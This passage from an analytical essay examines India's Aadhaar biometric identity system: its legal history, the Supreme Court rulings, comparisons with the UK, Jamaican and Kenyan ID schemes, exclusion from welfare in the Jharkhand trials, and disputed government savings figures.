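A key can be reissued because it is only a large random number. The card makes a new one, the state publishes a notice that the old one is void, and the stolen key becomes useless. A fingerprint is valuable as evidence because it stays the same for life, so it can't be reissued. UIDAI can change how it stores Meena's print, which would defeat a thief who had stolen only the stored summary, but it can't do anything about a thief who has the print itself.

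UIDAI can make copied fingerprints harder to use. Holders can lock their biometrics, and UIDAI's software looks for fakes made of silicone, wax and wood glue. It catches 99.5% of fakes but also rejects 0.5% of living fingers. Since April 2018, scanners have also had to encrypt the print inside the device. The auditors found no assurance that, before then, apps connected to the scanners could not store prints. UIDAI handled about 3.85 billion e-KYC requests in the last year before the change.

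### Attempts to soften the choice

UIDAI began to hide the number in 2018. A Virtual ID is a random sixteen-digit number that a resident can generate, use in place of the Aadhaar number, and later cancel. UIDAI also introduced tokens, which are strings that companies receive when they authenticate customers. A customer's token stays the same at one company but differs at every other. This is close to Austria's design, except that bodies legally required to use Aadhaar, including the largest users, could still receive the real number. Residents can also download a masked copy of their Aadhaar letter that shows only the last four digits, which is enough when a hotel asks for a photocopy.

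Eight years later, Trikanad, Katira and colleagues (2026), in *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, found the Virtual ID "present, but not widely supported". This is probably because services that already have the real number gain nothing by accepting a temporary one, and residents who offer one risk an argument at the counter.

Offline verification gives services more of a reason to change. The resident shows a code that UIDAI has signed electronically, and the service checks the signature without contacting UIDAI, so UIDAI doesn't learn where she used it. IANS's *Aadhaar app downloads cross 5 crore landmark* (2026) reported that more than 200 organisations had signed up by August 2026, and Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) put the number at 300 in early November. By comparison, News On AIR (2026) reported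 in September that more than 600 bodies used the Aadhaar platform and that it handled nearly 100 million authentications a day.

The newest attempt is the phone app that UIDAI unveiled on 30 January 2026. It lets people share selected details through a code, prove their age, lock their biometrics and see who has authenticated them. By August it had been downloaded 50 million times, equal to about 4% of the 1.34 billion active Aadhaar holders reported in Biometric Update's *UIDAI tightens rules on Baal Aadhaar, updates biometrics for 10M schoolchildren*. People without smartphones can't use it.

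The government keeps finding new uses for the number. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that households need biometric authentication to buy subsidised cooking gas from 1 October. The government has pulled back once, from a plan for a separate biometric database of phone users, in which nobody had yet enrolled. *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that ministers dropped the plan from the final rules eleven months after publishing a draft.

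### The case for one number

There is a good case for the single number, beginning with its value to people who had no papers. Zelazny, in a case study of the programme, argues that UIDAI designed it for authentication, unlike many older national identity schemes, and that using several biometrics together let more people enrol. Residents don't need a card, a phone or a password. The number is also portable, so when a labourer moves from Bihar to Kerala, a ration shop there can confirm the entitlement without writing to the old village.

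Aadhaar was also cheap. UIDAI spent about ₹129 billion between 2009 and March 2021 and issued 1.29 billion numbers, or roughly ₹100 each. That excludes what banks and state governments spent on connecting to the system. According to a survey cited by ICLE, Aadhaar cut the cost of checking a new customer's identity from about $12 to $0.06.

Most of these benefits come from having one register and one way of proving identity. They would remain if every department held a different token for the same person, as UIDAI's own tokens show. Only the shared number makes it easy to match records across departments, which lets the state find a man who draws two pensions or a taxpayer with an undeclared account. Finding such cases is a legitimate aim, but the same matching is the risk that Banerjee describes. People who trust the government to match records only for good reasons will think the number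 is worth having, and evidence about accuracy or cost will not persuade those who lack that trust.

### Could India still change it?

No Indian government has tried to retire the shared number. Opponents went to court, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the scheme but narrowed its compulsory uses. UIDAI partly reversed the original design by introducing Virtual IDs and tokens, but it let services keep using the shared number, and most did.

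UIDAI could issue tokens, but it was Parliament and the ministries that could rewrite the laws requiring the number itself. They also benefit most from being able to match records easily, so they have the least reason to reverse the choice.

Nobody has published an estimate of what a full reversal would cost. The departments and companies that store the number would do much of the work, since each would have to exchange it for a token and delete the original. This would be laborious but possible, and nobody would have to enrol again. Checking the deletions would be harder. UIDAI already requires organisations to keep Aadhaar numbers in separate, secure stores, and it could not assure the auditors that they did so.

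The number is random, so in principle UIDAI could issue everyone a new one, as it already does with Virtual IDs, but copies of the old numbers would still link old records to one another. UIDAI cannot replace fingerprints. A girl who gave hers at fifteen in 2015 will have the same ones in 2080, so any copies made of them would still match.

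## Building the system before passing the law

India's government created UIDAI by executive order in 2009, and the authority had issued close to a billion Aadhaar numbers before Parliament passed the first law about them, the Aadhaar Act, in 2016. Britain, Jamaica and Kenya wrote at least part of the law first, and all three abandoned or rebuilt their schemes before many people relied on them.

A government can put three legal checks in place before it starts enrolling people or afterwards. A statute sets out who may collect the data, what they may use it for and what happens to a person who refuses. A regulator hears complaints and can order the work to stop. An impact assessment is a written study of a system's risks, which the operator completes before processing anyone's data. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires the assessment to include a description of the planned processing,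 a judgment on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks to the people concerned, and the safeguards against them.

India still doesn't require such an assessment from most operators. Rajkotwala and Jadhav illustrate the possible consequences with Digi Yatra, the face-recognition scheme for airports. The government maintained that passengers' data stayed on their phones and was shared only with the airports. In 2024, when millions of travellers were already using the app, technical reporting alleged that it was also sending data to cloud servers associated with the private company that built it.

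### Seven years without a statute

The Planning Commission, the body that then drew up India's economic plans, set up UIDAI in January 2009. The government's lawyers concluded that ministers may act on any subject on which Parliament could legislate, so enrolment did not have to wait for a law. UIDAI issued its first numbers in September 2010, and a bill to give it a legal basis reached Parliament that December. A year later Parliament's finance committee rejected the bill and objected that UIDAI was issuing numbers without Parliament's approval. The government kept enrolling people without passing a revised bill.

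| Date | Event | Numbers issued by then (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Executive order creates UIDAI | None |
| December 2011 | Parliamentary committee rejects the first bill | 100 million |
| October 2012 | K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenges the scheme in the Supreme Court | 210 million |
| March 2016 | Parliament passes the Aadhaar Act | Just under 1 billion |
| September 2018 | Supreme Court upholds most of the Act | 1.22 billion |
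| July 2019 | Parliament amends the Act | 1.24 billion |
| January 2025 | New rules widen private use | 1.4 billion |

Puttaswamy's case took six years. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should lose a benefit for lacking an Aadhaar number. It then paused the case to decide whether Indians have a constitutional right to privacy, which the government denied. Nine judges ruled in August 2017 that they do. UIDAI issued about a billion numbers while the case was pending.

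The BJP-led government that took office in 2014 adopted the scheme it had inherited. It lacked a majority in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, so it introduced the 2016 bill as a money bill, a category for laws that deal only with taxes, borrowing and public spending. The upper house can suggest changes to a money bill but can't block it. The Rajya Sabha proposed five changes, including letting people leave the scheme, deleting the clause that opened Aadhaar to private companies, and narrowing the exception for national security. The lower house rejected all five the same day. Two and a half years later, the Supreme Court ruled against both the private-company clause and the national-security exception.

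The Act also declared that everything UIDAI had done since 2009 counted as validly done under the Act. This included collecting people's fingerprints before any statute governed the practice.

### What the court kept and what it removed

On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Act four to one, with Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissenting. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three judges. Bar and Bench reported that Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed with them except on three issues.

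The most important provision the majority upheld was section 7, which lets the state require Aadhaar from anyone claiming a benefit paid for from the central government's main account. BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar*, a summary of the 567-page majority opinion, reports that the judges also accepted the Act's passage as a money bill, treating section 7 as its core and the rest as incidental. They let the government keep requiring the number from taxpayers too, because it helped to find people with two tax identities.

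The judges removed several other uses. The Hindu's *Highlights of the Aadhaar verdict* lists school admissions, the central examinations board and the entrance test for medical colleges, none of which could still require the number. The court also struck down the rules that made people link it to bank accounts and mobile phones, because they failed the test of proportionality. That test asks whether a limit on a right has a legitimate aim, serves that aim, goes no further than it must and strikes a fair balance. The bank rule had a legitimate aim, catching money launderers, but it applied to every account holder in the country, including people not suspected of anything.

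Three sections of the Act also changed. Section 33(2) had let a senior civil servant order the release of identity data for national security, and IndiaSpend reports that the judges wanted a judicial officer, such as a sitting High Court judge, to approve such orders. Section 47 had allowed only UIDAI to file criminal complaints under the Act, and the court extended that right to people whose data had been misused. Section 57 had let companies use Aadhaar to check identity for any purpose, under a law or just a contract.

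Newspapers reported that the court had struck down all of section 57. According to the judgment's headnotes on Supreme Today, a case-law site, the judges struck out only the part that allowed companies and individuals to rely on a contract, and limited use to purposes backed by law. On that reading, Parliament could let companies back in by passing a law, which it soon did.

Aadhaar's scale was part of the majority's reasoning. The judges accepted a figure of 99.76% for the accuracy of its biometric checks. They argued that closing the scheme would harm the many people it worked for in order to protect the few it failed, and that the government should fix the failures instead. This argument wasn't available in 2010, when nobody yet used a fingerprint to collect grain. Banerjee adds that the court's tolerance of some wrongful exclusion rested substantially on the claim that Aadhaar reliably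 prevents duplicates. The national auditor didn't find fault with that claim until after the ruling, in the 2021 report.

Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act. He called its passage as a money bill a fraud on the Constitution, since many of its provisions had nothing to do with public spending, and he thought section 7 arbitrary. His remedy is the closest India has come to a plan for reversing Aadhaar. The government would have kept the data for a year without using it, and would have had to destroy it if Parliament hadn't passed a proper law by then. Phone companies would have had two weeks to delete their customers' Aadhaar details. No other judge voted for this remedy, but it shows that a complete reversal was at least conceivable with 1.2 billion people enrolled.

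### How private use came back

The government restored much of the private use within six months, first by an emergency ordinance in March 2019 and then by an amending Act in July. Both houses passed the amendment, so the complaint about the money bill doesn't apply to it. Banks and phone companies could again check customers by Aadhaar if the customer chose it over other documents. The amendment removed Section 57 but allowed authentication by any body that met UIDAI's privacy standards and was authorized by law, or that served a purpose the government prescribed in the interest of the state.

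On national security, Parliament required a more senior civil servant to sign the order but did not involve a judge. It did follow the ruling on complaints, so individuals can now file them.

On 31 January 2025 the information technology ministry extended its 2020 rules on Aadhaar authentication, which had covered only government bodies, to private ones. A company may now propose to use it for a service in the public interest, and the ministry responsible for that sector forwards the proposal if it approves. The government gave travel, hospitality, health care and online shopping as examples. The customer must still consent and a ministry must approve each purpose, so the rules are tighter than the old section 57. But a hotel or an online shop can now get access that most reporters thought the 2018 judgment had ruled out.

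### Britain destroyed its register

The British government wrote the law first. Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006, after several years of argument, and the first cards, for foreign nationals, appeared in November 2008, according to a 2009 UK government report. In September 2009 the government announced the appointment of an Identity Commissioner to oversee the accuracy, security and use of the identity register on the public's behalf. British citizens in Greater Manchester could apply from the end of that year. Enrolment was voluntary and cost £30, and few people wanted a card.

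Parliament, rather than a court, ended the UK's identity card scheme. Both parties in the coalition that took power in May 2010 had promised to abolish it, and they did so in their first Home Office bill. Section 3 of the *Identity Documents Act 2010* gave ministers two months to destroy everything in the register. According to the Home Office's *National identity register destroyed as government consigns ID card scheme to history*, contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 back-up tapes holding the details of 15,000 people. The cards became invalid on 22 January 2011, and cardholders got no refund.

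Green (2011), in *Cancellation of the ID card scheme and destruction of the National Identity Register*, put the cost of shutting down the systems and destroying the data at £375,000, and the cost of ending or changing suppliers' contracts at £2.253 million. The total is high per person, at about £175 per cardholder, but small compared with the £86 million the government expected to save over four years. Ministers had already spent more than £250 million developing the scheme, which they couldn't recover. Damian Green, the minister in charge, placed the contractors' certificates of destruction in the library of Parliament, which is unusually good evidence that the data was deleted.

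The reversal applied only to citizens. Pinsent Masons' *Government to scrap ID card scheme within 100 days* noted that foreign residents would still get biometric permits. The government had expected to issue 75,000 cards to foreigners by November 2009, five times the number of people whose details were later destroyed. The decision did not bind later governments, and in September 2025 another Labour government announced a new digital identity scheme, though it has no old register to build on.

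### Jamaica's court acted before enrolment

Jamaica passed its National Identification and Registration Act in 2017. The Act would have required every citizen and resident to enrol and give biometric data or pay a fine, and allowed public bodies to refuse service to anyone without an identification number. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, sued before the government had enrolled the public.

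Three judges struck down the entire Act in April 2019, in *Julian Robinson v Attorney General of Jamaica*, before anyone depended on the system. They found that compulsory enrolment violated the right to privacy and that the Act had too many unlawful parts to remove individually. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes relied heavily on Chandrachud's dissent, then less than seven months old, and preferred it to the Indian majority's reasoning.

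Jamaica had no register to destroy. The project, which had a US$68 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank, continued, and Parliament passed a new Act in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary. The judgment delayed the government by about two and a half years.

### Kenya's court set conditions

In late 2018, Kenya's National Assembly created a national register through an omnibus act that amended many unrelated laws. Each person would get a number, the Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili). The act's definition of biometrics included earlobe geometry, voice and DNA, and the act also provided for collecting the satellite coordinates of people's homes. Kenya had no data protection law or regulator, and no impact assessment had been done, when officials began mass registration in 2019. They registered 37.7 million people, about four in five Kenyans, according to The Standard's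 *MPs call for special audit on Huduma Namba deal*.

The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, sued along with two human rights bodies. One of its witnesses, the security expert Anand Venkatanarayanan, had given evidence against Aadhaar in India, and he told the court that the Kenyan design was similar. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act after the hearing ended but before the judges ruled.

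In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), three judges of the High Court of Kenya struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. They accepted that some people risked exclusion but did not think this made the system unconstitutional. They let the government use the rest of the data once it had enacted comprehensive regulations. Muthoni (2024) reported in *Revealed* that the Forum's lawyer later complained on appeal that this conditional permission was a mistake, because the state pressed on without meeting the condition.

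The interior ministry drafted regulations, which CIPIT reviewed in *The Draft Registration of Persons (NIIMS) Regulations 2020*. In November 2020 the ministry announced that it would issue cards. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, went back to court because nobody had done an impact assessment. The state replied that the Data Protection Act couldn't apply to data it had collected before the Act existed. The new Data Commissioner, whose office the Act had created, joined the case to argue that complaints should have come to her first. In *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya rejected the state's defence. He held that the right to privacy came from the constitution and was older than the Act, and that a state that "chose to put the cart before the horse" had to live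 with the result. He quashed the rollout of the cards and ordered an assessment.

The government had by then spent Sh10 billion, roughly $90 million, and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. That is about Sh265 for each person registered. The Court of Appeal refused to let the state carry on without the data protection impact assessment. TechCabal's *Kenya discontinues Huduma Namba, takes another try at digital identities* reports that more than half of those registered never collected a card.

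William Ruto, who became president in 2022, called the project a complete fraud and replaced it with another number, the Maisha Namba. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the court halted that too, in December 2023, because the government had again not done an impact assessment. The halt lasted until February 2024, and a second court order stopped the cards for about a month in mid-2024. The project has grown quickly since then, and The Star (2026) reported that the state had produced over 1.5 million identity cards between January and May 2026.

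### Does early review make reversal cheap?

| Country | People enrolled at the time | Who intervened | Cost | What became of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, 2019 | None of the public | Constitutional court | About two and a half years' delay | There was none |
| United Kingdom, 2010–11 | 15,000 cardholders | New government and Parliament | £2.6 million to close | Wiped and shredded |
| Kenya, 2020–23 | 37.7 million | High Court, then a new president | About Sh10 billion spent, plus the price of a successor | No public account |
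| India, 2018 | 1.22 billion | Supreme Court, which narrowed the uses | No published estimate | Kept |

The table fits the claim that early legal review makes a system easy to reverse, while late review leads to reversal in name only. But it may overstate the effect of timing, because the number of people enrolled isn't an independent cause. Britain's register was small partly because the public didn't want the cards, and an unpopular scheme is easy to abolish at any size. A government determined enough to enrol a billion people without a statute will probably also resist court rulings more stubbornly.

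The majority on India's Supreme Court cited existing users as a reason for keeping the scheme, so enrolment directly affected the result. In Jamaica, Robinson could sue before enrolment because there was already an Act to challenge, with its penalties written down. When Puttaswamy sued in 2012, he had only an executive order to challenge, and the scheme kept changing for years while his case continued.

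Kenya's judges stopped the Huduma cards even though the state had already registered most of the population. They could do that because hardly anyone needed a card to eat or get paid. Whether a court can stop a system seems to depend more on how much people rely on it than on how many have enrolled. In India, reliance grew with enrollment only because the government tied the ID number to rations and bank accounts as it enrolled people.

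Factors other than the order of events also mattered. India had an early review, a 2011 committee report, when about 100 million numbers had been issued. It had no effect because the committee could reject a bill but couldn't stop the executive from proceeding without one. Passing a law first also doesn't ensure that the law is good. Jamaica's first Act was worse for citizens than India's, and Kenya's omnibus act gave the state a legal basis without protecting anyone.

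### The cost of waiting

Britain could drop its cards because nearly everyone there already had a passport, a driving licence or a bank account. India could not assume that, and a critic may fairly say that the comparison favours countries with less need for an ID system. Wealth doesn't explain much of the difference, though, since Kenya's income per head is close to India's and its courts stopped its scheme twice. The judges matter more. India's case might have ended differently with two more votes for Chandrachud's view or fewer years of delay, and a theory based on enrolment numbers can't rule that out.

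Delay does harm people without papers. When the Kenyan court halted Maisha Namba in December 2023, Kenya stopped issuing new identity cards altogether. Biometric Update's *Kenyans suffer huge ID card backlog* reports that about 10,000 people usually apply each day, and its *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction* puts the queue at 600,000 when the halt ended some eleven weeks later. Someone who turned 18 during the halt could not easily open a bank account or take a formal job. But the halt had this effect because the government had replaced the old card with the new one instead of issuing both. If it had kept printing the old cards until the assessment was ready, the order would have delayed only the Maisha Namba project.

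India's case for haste was weaker than it looked. In 2015, UIDAI told a right-to-information applicant that it had issued about 219,000 of some 835 million Aadhaar numbers, or 0.03%, through introducers, who vouch for residents with no documents. Nearly everyone else already had some paper to show. Aadhaar was still useful to them, since a village ration card doesn't open a bank account in another state. But spending a year or two on a proper statute would have left few people without any identity documents, and the state could have enrolled that group first under a short temporary law.

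### What could no longer be undone

Opponents sought a reversal in all four countries and kept trying in India. In January 2021 the Supreme Court there refused to review its judgment, again by four to one with Chandrachud dissenting.

A single institution rarely had the power to reverse one of these systems. Britain's government was an exception, since it could repeal the Act, cancel the contracts and shred the disks. Kenya's judges could forbid the cards, but only the ministry could say where the data was, and it had reasons to keep the data. In May 2024, when the president's replacement system was already in use, the ministry's lawyers were still defending the old one in the Court of Appeal and offering evidence that the data was safe. India's judges could strike out clauses, but Parliament could write new ones that served much the same purpose.

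Closing a scheme cost little wherever anyone counted, but replacing one is more expensive. In Kenya, Ruto promised a successor for no more than Sh1 billion, but Nation's *Ruto's expensive obsession with new digital systems hits Sh147 billion* puts Maisha Namba at Sh12 billion, with another Sh31 billion for supplying the cards. In India, the cost of replacing Aadhaar would include a new way to check identity at every ration shop, pension office and bank that now relies on it.

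Kenya is the clearest example of how data can outlast the scheme that collected it. Biometric Update's *Kenya approves Maisha Namba, plans launch this month with $6.8M budget* reports that when the government launched Maisha Namba, the official in charge, Julius Bitok, said Kenyans wouldn't have to give their biometrics again "because we will use the existing database". He didn't say which database. In August 2025 the MP Stephen Mule asked Parliament where the data from the 2019 registration had gone, and People Daily's *MP questions fate of Huduma Namba data, pushes for single ID system* (2025) records no reply.

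The majority in India's Supreme Court ruling wrote that people who enrolled before the Act and refused their consent should be able to leave. The 2019 amendment gave this right only to people enrolled as children, who can cancel their number within six months of turning 18. An adult who gave ten fingerprints in 2012, when no statute covered their collection, cannot withdraw them.

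## Voluntary in law, required in practice

The Aadhaar Act entitles every resident of India to a number but doesn't order anyone to get one. Kapil Paikra, a man in Chhattisgarh, lost his subsidised grain because he hadn't submitted an Aadhaar number. He never got one because a road accident in 2009 had left him bedridden before enrolment began. His wife asked, "Can I carry his bed to the Aadhaar enrolment centre?" The economist Reetika Khera met the family in 2017 and reports the case in *Aadhaar: Uniquely Indian Dystopia?* (2019).

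Legal compulsion means that a law orders people to obtain or use something, as Jamaica's first identity Act did under threat of a fine. Under conditional compulsion, people may refuse but then lose a particular benefit, as Paikra did. Under practical compulsion, which is harder to prove, the rules allow an alternative, but it doesn't work or takes so much time or money that hardly anyone can use it. Repealing a clause can end legal compulsion, but practical compulsion lasts until every shop and office has a working alternative.

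### Rations, wages, tolls and Estonia's card

India's food security law of 2013 promises cheap grain every month to about 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population. Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act lets the government ask these people for their Aadhaar number. The Supreme Court upheld that section in 2018 but barred banks from making the same demand. Seminar's *Seeing the poor* criticises the judges for protecting the middle class more carefully than the poor. Section 7 also promises "alternate and viable means of identification" to anyone who has no number, so the legal requirement is mild.

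In practice it is much stricter. *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) draws on a decade of fieldwork in rural India, including Rajasthan. Each month someone from the household goes to the ration shop, where the dealer connects a machine to the internet, enters the ration card number and picks the family member who will scan a finger. If the scans keep failing, the machine can send a code to the phone number registered with Aadhaar. If neither works, the household gets no grain.

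India's rural employment guarantee, which promised each rural household 100 days of paid work a year, used Aadhaar numbers to route wages. A worker's job card had to carry her Aadhaar number, her bank had to link an account to it, and NPCI's directory had to show which bank that was. If any of these links was missing, the wage could not be paid through this system. After several postponements, the government made this method compulsory on 1 January 2024. By its own data, about 18 million active workers, or 12.7%, did not yet meet the conditions. It offered exemptions case by case. Workers could legally refuse to have an Aadhaar number, but without one or an exemption, they could go unpaid for work they had already done.

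FASTag is a windscreen sticker with a radio chip that lets toll gates on Indian highways take money from a linked account. New cars have been legally required to carry one since December 2017. Trikanad and colleagues class it as mandatory because drivers without one pay more. The government doubled their toll in 2021, and new rules in November 2025 cut the surcharge to 25% for those who pay through UPI. On a ₹100 toll, a driver without a tag now pays an extra ₹25 through UPI or ₹100 in cash. Drivers can pay the surcharge and carry on, but people can't pay a ration shop more to get grain without a check.

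Estonian law goes further than Indian law by requiring every resident citizen aged 15 or over to hold an identity card, though there is no fine for not having one. But it doesn't require people to use the card online. When Estonia first allowed internet voting with the card in 2005, about 2% of voters voted online. Just over half did in the 2023 parliamentary election, and polling stations still accepted paper ballots. During the 2017 suspension, the flawed cards remained valid as photo identity, and people could use a phone-based key or visit an office.

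| System | Does a law order people to have it? | What happens without it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar in food rations | No | No grain | Phone code, if the household has a registered phone |
| Aadhaar in rural wages | No | Late or missing pay | Exemptions case by case |
| FASTag | Yes, for new cars | Higher toll | Pay by UPI or cash |
| Estonia's identity card | Yes, with no fine | Some online services unavailable | Offices, paper, phone-based keys |

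The law is strictest in the two cases where refusing does the least harm. The last two columns are therefore a better guide than the statute to whether a system is voluntary. Trikanad and colleagues similarly call Aadhaar's e-KYC service "essentially mandatory" because people need it in practice for welfare, phone connections and finance.

### What the Andhra Pradesh trial tested

Governments justify this compulsion by saying it prevents fraud. The best evidence that biometric checks can do this comes from a smartcard programme older than Aadhaar, which the state of Andhra Pradesh started in 2006 on its own database. According to *Smartcards for smarter payments*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, workers and pensioners had previously given their papers to local officials, who collected the payments for them at a post office. The money often came late, and some disappeared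 on the way. With the new card, the state paid into an account in the recipient's own name, and she proved her identity with a fingerprint.

For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) worked with the state to randomise the order in which 157 sub-districts, home to about 19 million people, received the cards, and compared the early areas with those still waiting. After two years the early areas had moved only about half of their payments to the new system, but wages came faster and more predictably, leakage fell, and people did not lose access to the scheme. Leakage is the difference between the wages officials reported paying and the wages households said they received. An early version of the paper put the fall at 10.8 percentage points, so about ₹11 more of every ₹100 officials reported paying reached the workers.

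The state spent as much as before, and the gain went to the workers. It probably helped that the fingerprint check worked offline and that staff had generous powers to pay someone by hand if it failed. This is good evidence for biometric payment systems that still pay people when the check fails, but we can learn little from it about systems that turn them away.

### What happened in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, used Aadhaar in its ration shops and made much less allowance for failures. It first installed fingerprint machines and told households to link their ration cards to their Aadhaar numbers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar again randomised the order of the rollout for this phase, across 132 sub-districts in ten districts, with a sample representing 15.1 million people.

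The economists found no fall in leakage from the machines alone. The number of households getting no grain rose by an estimated 2.4%, mostly among those who had not linked their cards. Others made more wasted trips to the shop. The government saved nothing, which was unsurprising because it kept sending dealers the full amount of grain whatever the machines recorded.

In July 2017 the state began to use the records, a step officials called reconciliation. Suppose a dealer receives 20 kg of rice for a household and the machine shows that nobody collected it. The government assumes he still has the rice and sends him 20 kg less the next month. If he has sold it, he must find the 20 kg himself or turn somebody away. Jharkhand applied the rule to past months as well. According to the records, dealers in the early areas had an average of 7.7 tonnes of grain in stock by the end of June, about a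 month's supply, but many had already disposed of it.

In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in those areas received no rations. Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state suspended the policy within four months. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

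The state had meanwhile cancelled ration cards that people hadn't linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake. The study found that Jharkhand cancelled about 6% of cards in the ten districts between October 2016 and May 2018, and The Wire reported that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. One of these households was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. The state government attributed her death to malaria.

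### The dispute over Jharkhand

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and two colleagues surveyed 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017 and called the fingerprint requirement "pain without gain". The larger trial's findings about the machines were consistent with theirs, but the two groups disagreed about reconciliation.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (September 2020), Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accused the trial's researchers of telling the public that the experiment had shown a fall in leakage. The randomised part had shown none, and the fall came from comparing leakage before and after reconciliation, which began everywhere at once. They also described the fall as a temporary recovery of old losses, because the government was taking back grain that dealers had siphoned off earlier. On their reading of the trial's estimates, leakage in the fourth month was above the earlier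 trend while households were still getting less.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have told readers which result was experimental, but they defended the result itself. Grain deliveries fell sharply in July 2017 and recovered when the policy ended, with no similar drop in sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. Dealers in the early areas also expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, from about ₹81,200 to ₹22,800, which suggests they expected to steal less.

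The groups also relied on different figures. In the first month, 66% of the reduction in grain came from leakage and 34% from what households received. Over all four months, the shares were 51% and 49%. Muralidharan and his colleagues prefer the first-month figures because the state enforced the rules most closely then. But the state relaxed the rules because people were going without food, so a forecast based on the first month assumes that the next government will be willing to ignore similar complaints.

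The researchers also estimated that if every dealer had started with a zero balance, leakage would have fallen by less than it did, but still significantly, and households would not have lost significantly. This was possible because shops in the early areas had eleven months of recorded stock to account for and the others only two. The method is reasonable, but no group of shops actually started with a zero balance, and the critics called it very speculative.

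In November, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) ended their side of the exchange with *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, where they asked whether a reform that collapsed within weeks was an achievement. There seems to be convincing evidence that leakage fell briefly, but no evidence that the fall lasted. The larger disagreement is about Jharkhand's government. Muralidharan and his colleagues think the two states' results differed mainly because Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service while Jharkhand wanted to save money. They advise designing the checks around the people who use them, but Drèze and his colleagues doubted that Jharkhand would do this.

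Neither version of the ration reform could stop a dealer from scanning a recipient's finger and handing over 15 kg instead of 20. Drèze and his colleagues note that such short rations had virtually disappeared in neighbouring Chhattisgarh without fingerprint machines.

### What the savings figures count

The government claims far more than either trial found. DBT Bharat's official table, *Estimated Benefits/ Gains from DBT and Other Governance Reforms*, puts total gains at ₹5.14 trillion up to March 2025. DBT, or direct benefit transfer, is the payment of subsidies into people's bank accounts. Food rations account for ₹3.13 trillion, or 61% of the total, and the table lists this figure beside the deletion of 63.6 million ration cards. In October 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Digital India plugged welfare leakages* (2026), Modi said that direct transfers had kept nearly ₹5 trillion out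 of the "wrong hands".

The table's notes don't support that description. The cooking gas entry includes 11.6 million customers who gave up their subsidy voluntarily, and the fertiliser entry is a fall in sales. In the edition for March 2018, UIDAI noted that the deleted ration cards included "some due to migration, death etc." The current note describes all 63.6 million as duplicate, fake or non-existent. Removing a dead person's name is sensible, but it isn't the same as detecting fraud, and if a genuine family loses its card, the table counts that as a gain.

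Job cards under the employment guarantee raise the same problem. The Wire reported that fake and duplicate cards made up less than 13% of the 9.4 million deleted in 2016–17, according to official replies to Drèze. Khera (2017) concluded in *Impact of Aadhaar in Welfare Programmes* that what is counted as savings is often the denial of a legal entitlement. To measure fraud, researchers have to visit a sample of the deleted households, as they did in Jharkhand.

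The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* stated that India's move to digital transfers could save over $11 billion a year, and the government repeated this claim to the Supreme Court in April 2017. *Aadhaar's $11-billion question* (Dreze and Khera 2018) traces the figure through a footnote to a brief by Shweta Banerjee, in which $11 billion was the government's entire annual spending on major cash transfers.

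The Bank then replaced the footnote with a calculation. It applied the 10.8% from the Andhra Pradesh smartcards, and an 11–14% fall in purchases of subsidised cooking gas during another reform, to $70–100 billion of welfare spending. This gave savings of $8–14 billion, with a midpoint of $11 billion. Dreze and Khera found that the $100 billion total included roads, bridges and wildlife, and that the $70 billion total included fertiliser and petroleum subsidies. The Wire's *The curious case of the World Bank and Aadhaar savings* adds that the smartcard trial had found no fall in government spending, so it could not be used to extrapolate a fiscal saving.

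Scroll.in's *Why Indian ministers shouldn't cite World Bank* quotes February 2018 emails in which a senior Bank official wrote that the estimate was "potential, and not actual" and depended on an accountable government. Ministers kept citing it. The government has described its own total more carefully in Parliament than in speeches. In an August 2025 reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, it credited "DBT and other governance reforms" with removing fake beneficiaries and did not separate out Aadhaar's share. That April, however, the Press Information Bureau had attributed the food savings largely to Aadhaar checks on ration cards.

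Deletions from the newest welfare rolls are hard to interpret. Maharashtra's Ladki Bahin scheme pays poorer women ₹1,500 a month. In September 2025 the state told recipients to complete an Aadhaar-based check that also covered a husband or father. Business Today's *92 lakh beneficiaries removed from Maharashtra’s Ladki Bahin Yojana after verification* (2026) reported in July that the state had removed 9.2 million women, more than a third of recipients. Officials estimated that these women had received about ₹140 billion, or roughly ten monthly payments each. In August, Hindustan Times' *₹9,605 cr was paid to ineligible beneficiaries of Ladki Bahin scheme* (2026) reported, from official data, that ineligible women had received ₹96 billion.

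Some of those women were surely ineligible, since the state had paid them before checking their eligibility. But a woman who earned too much and a widow who couldn't supply a husband's number could both fail the same check. Without counts of removals by reason and of successful appeals, neither total can show how much fraud the state stopped.

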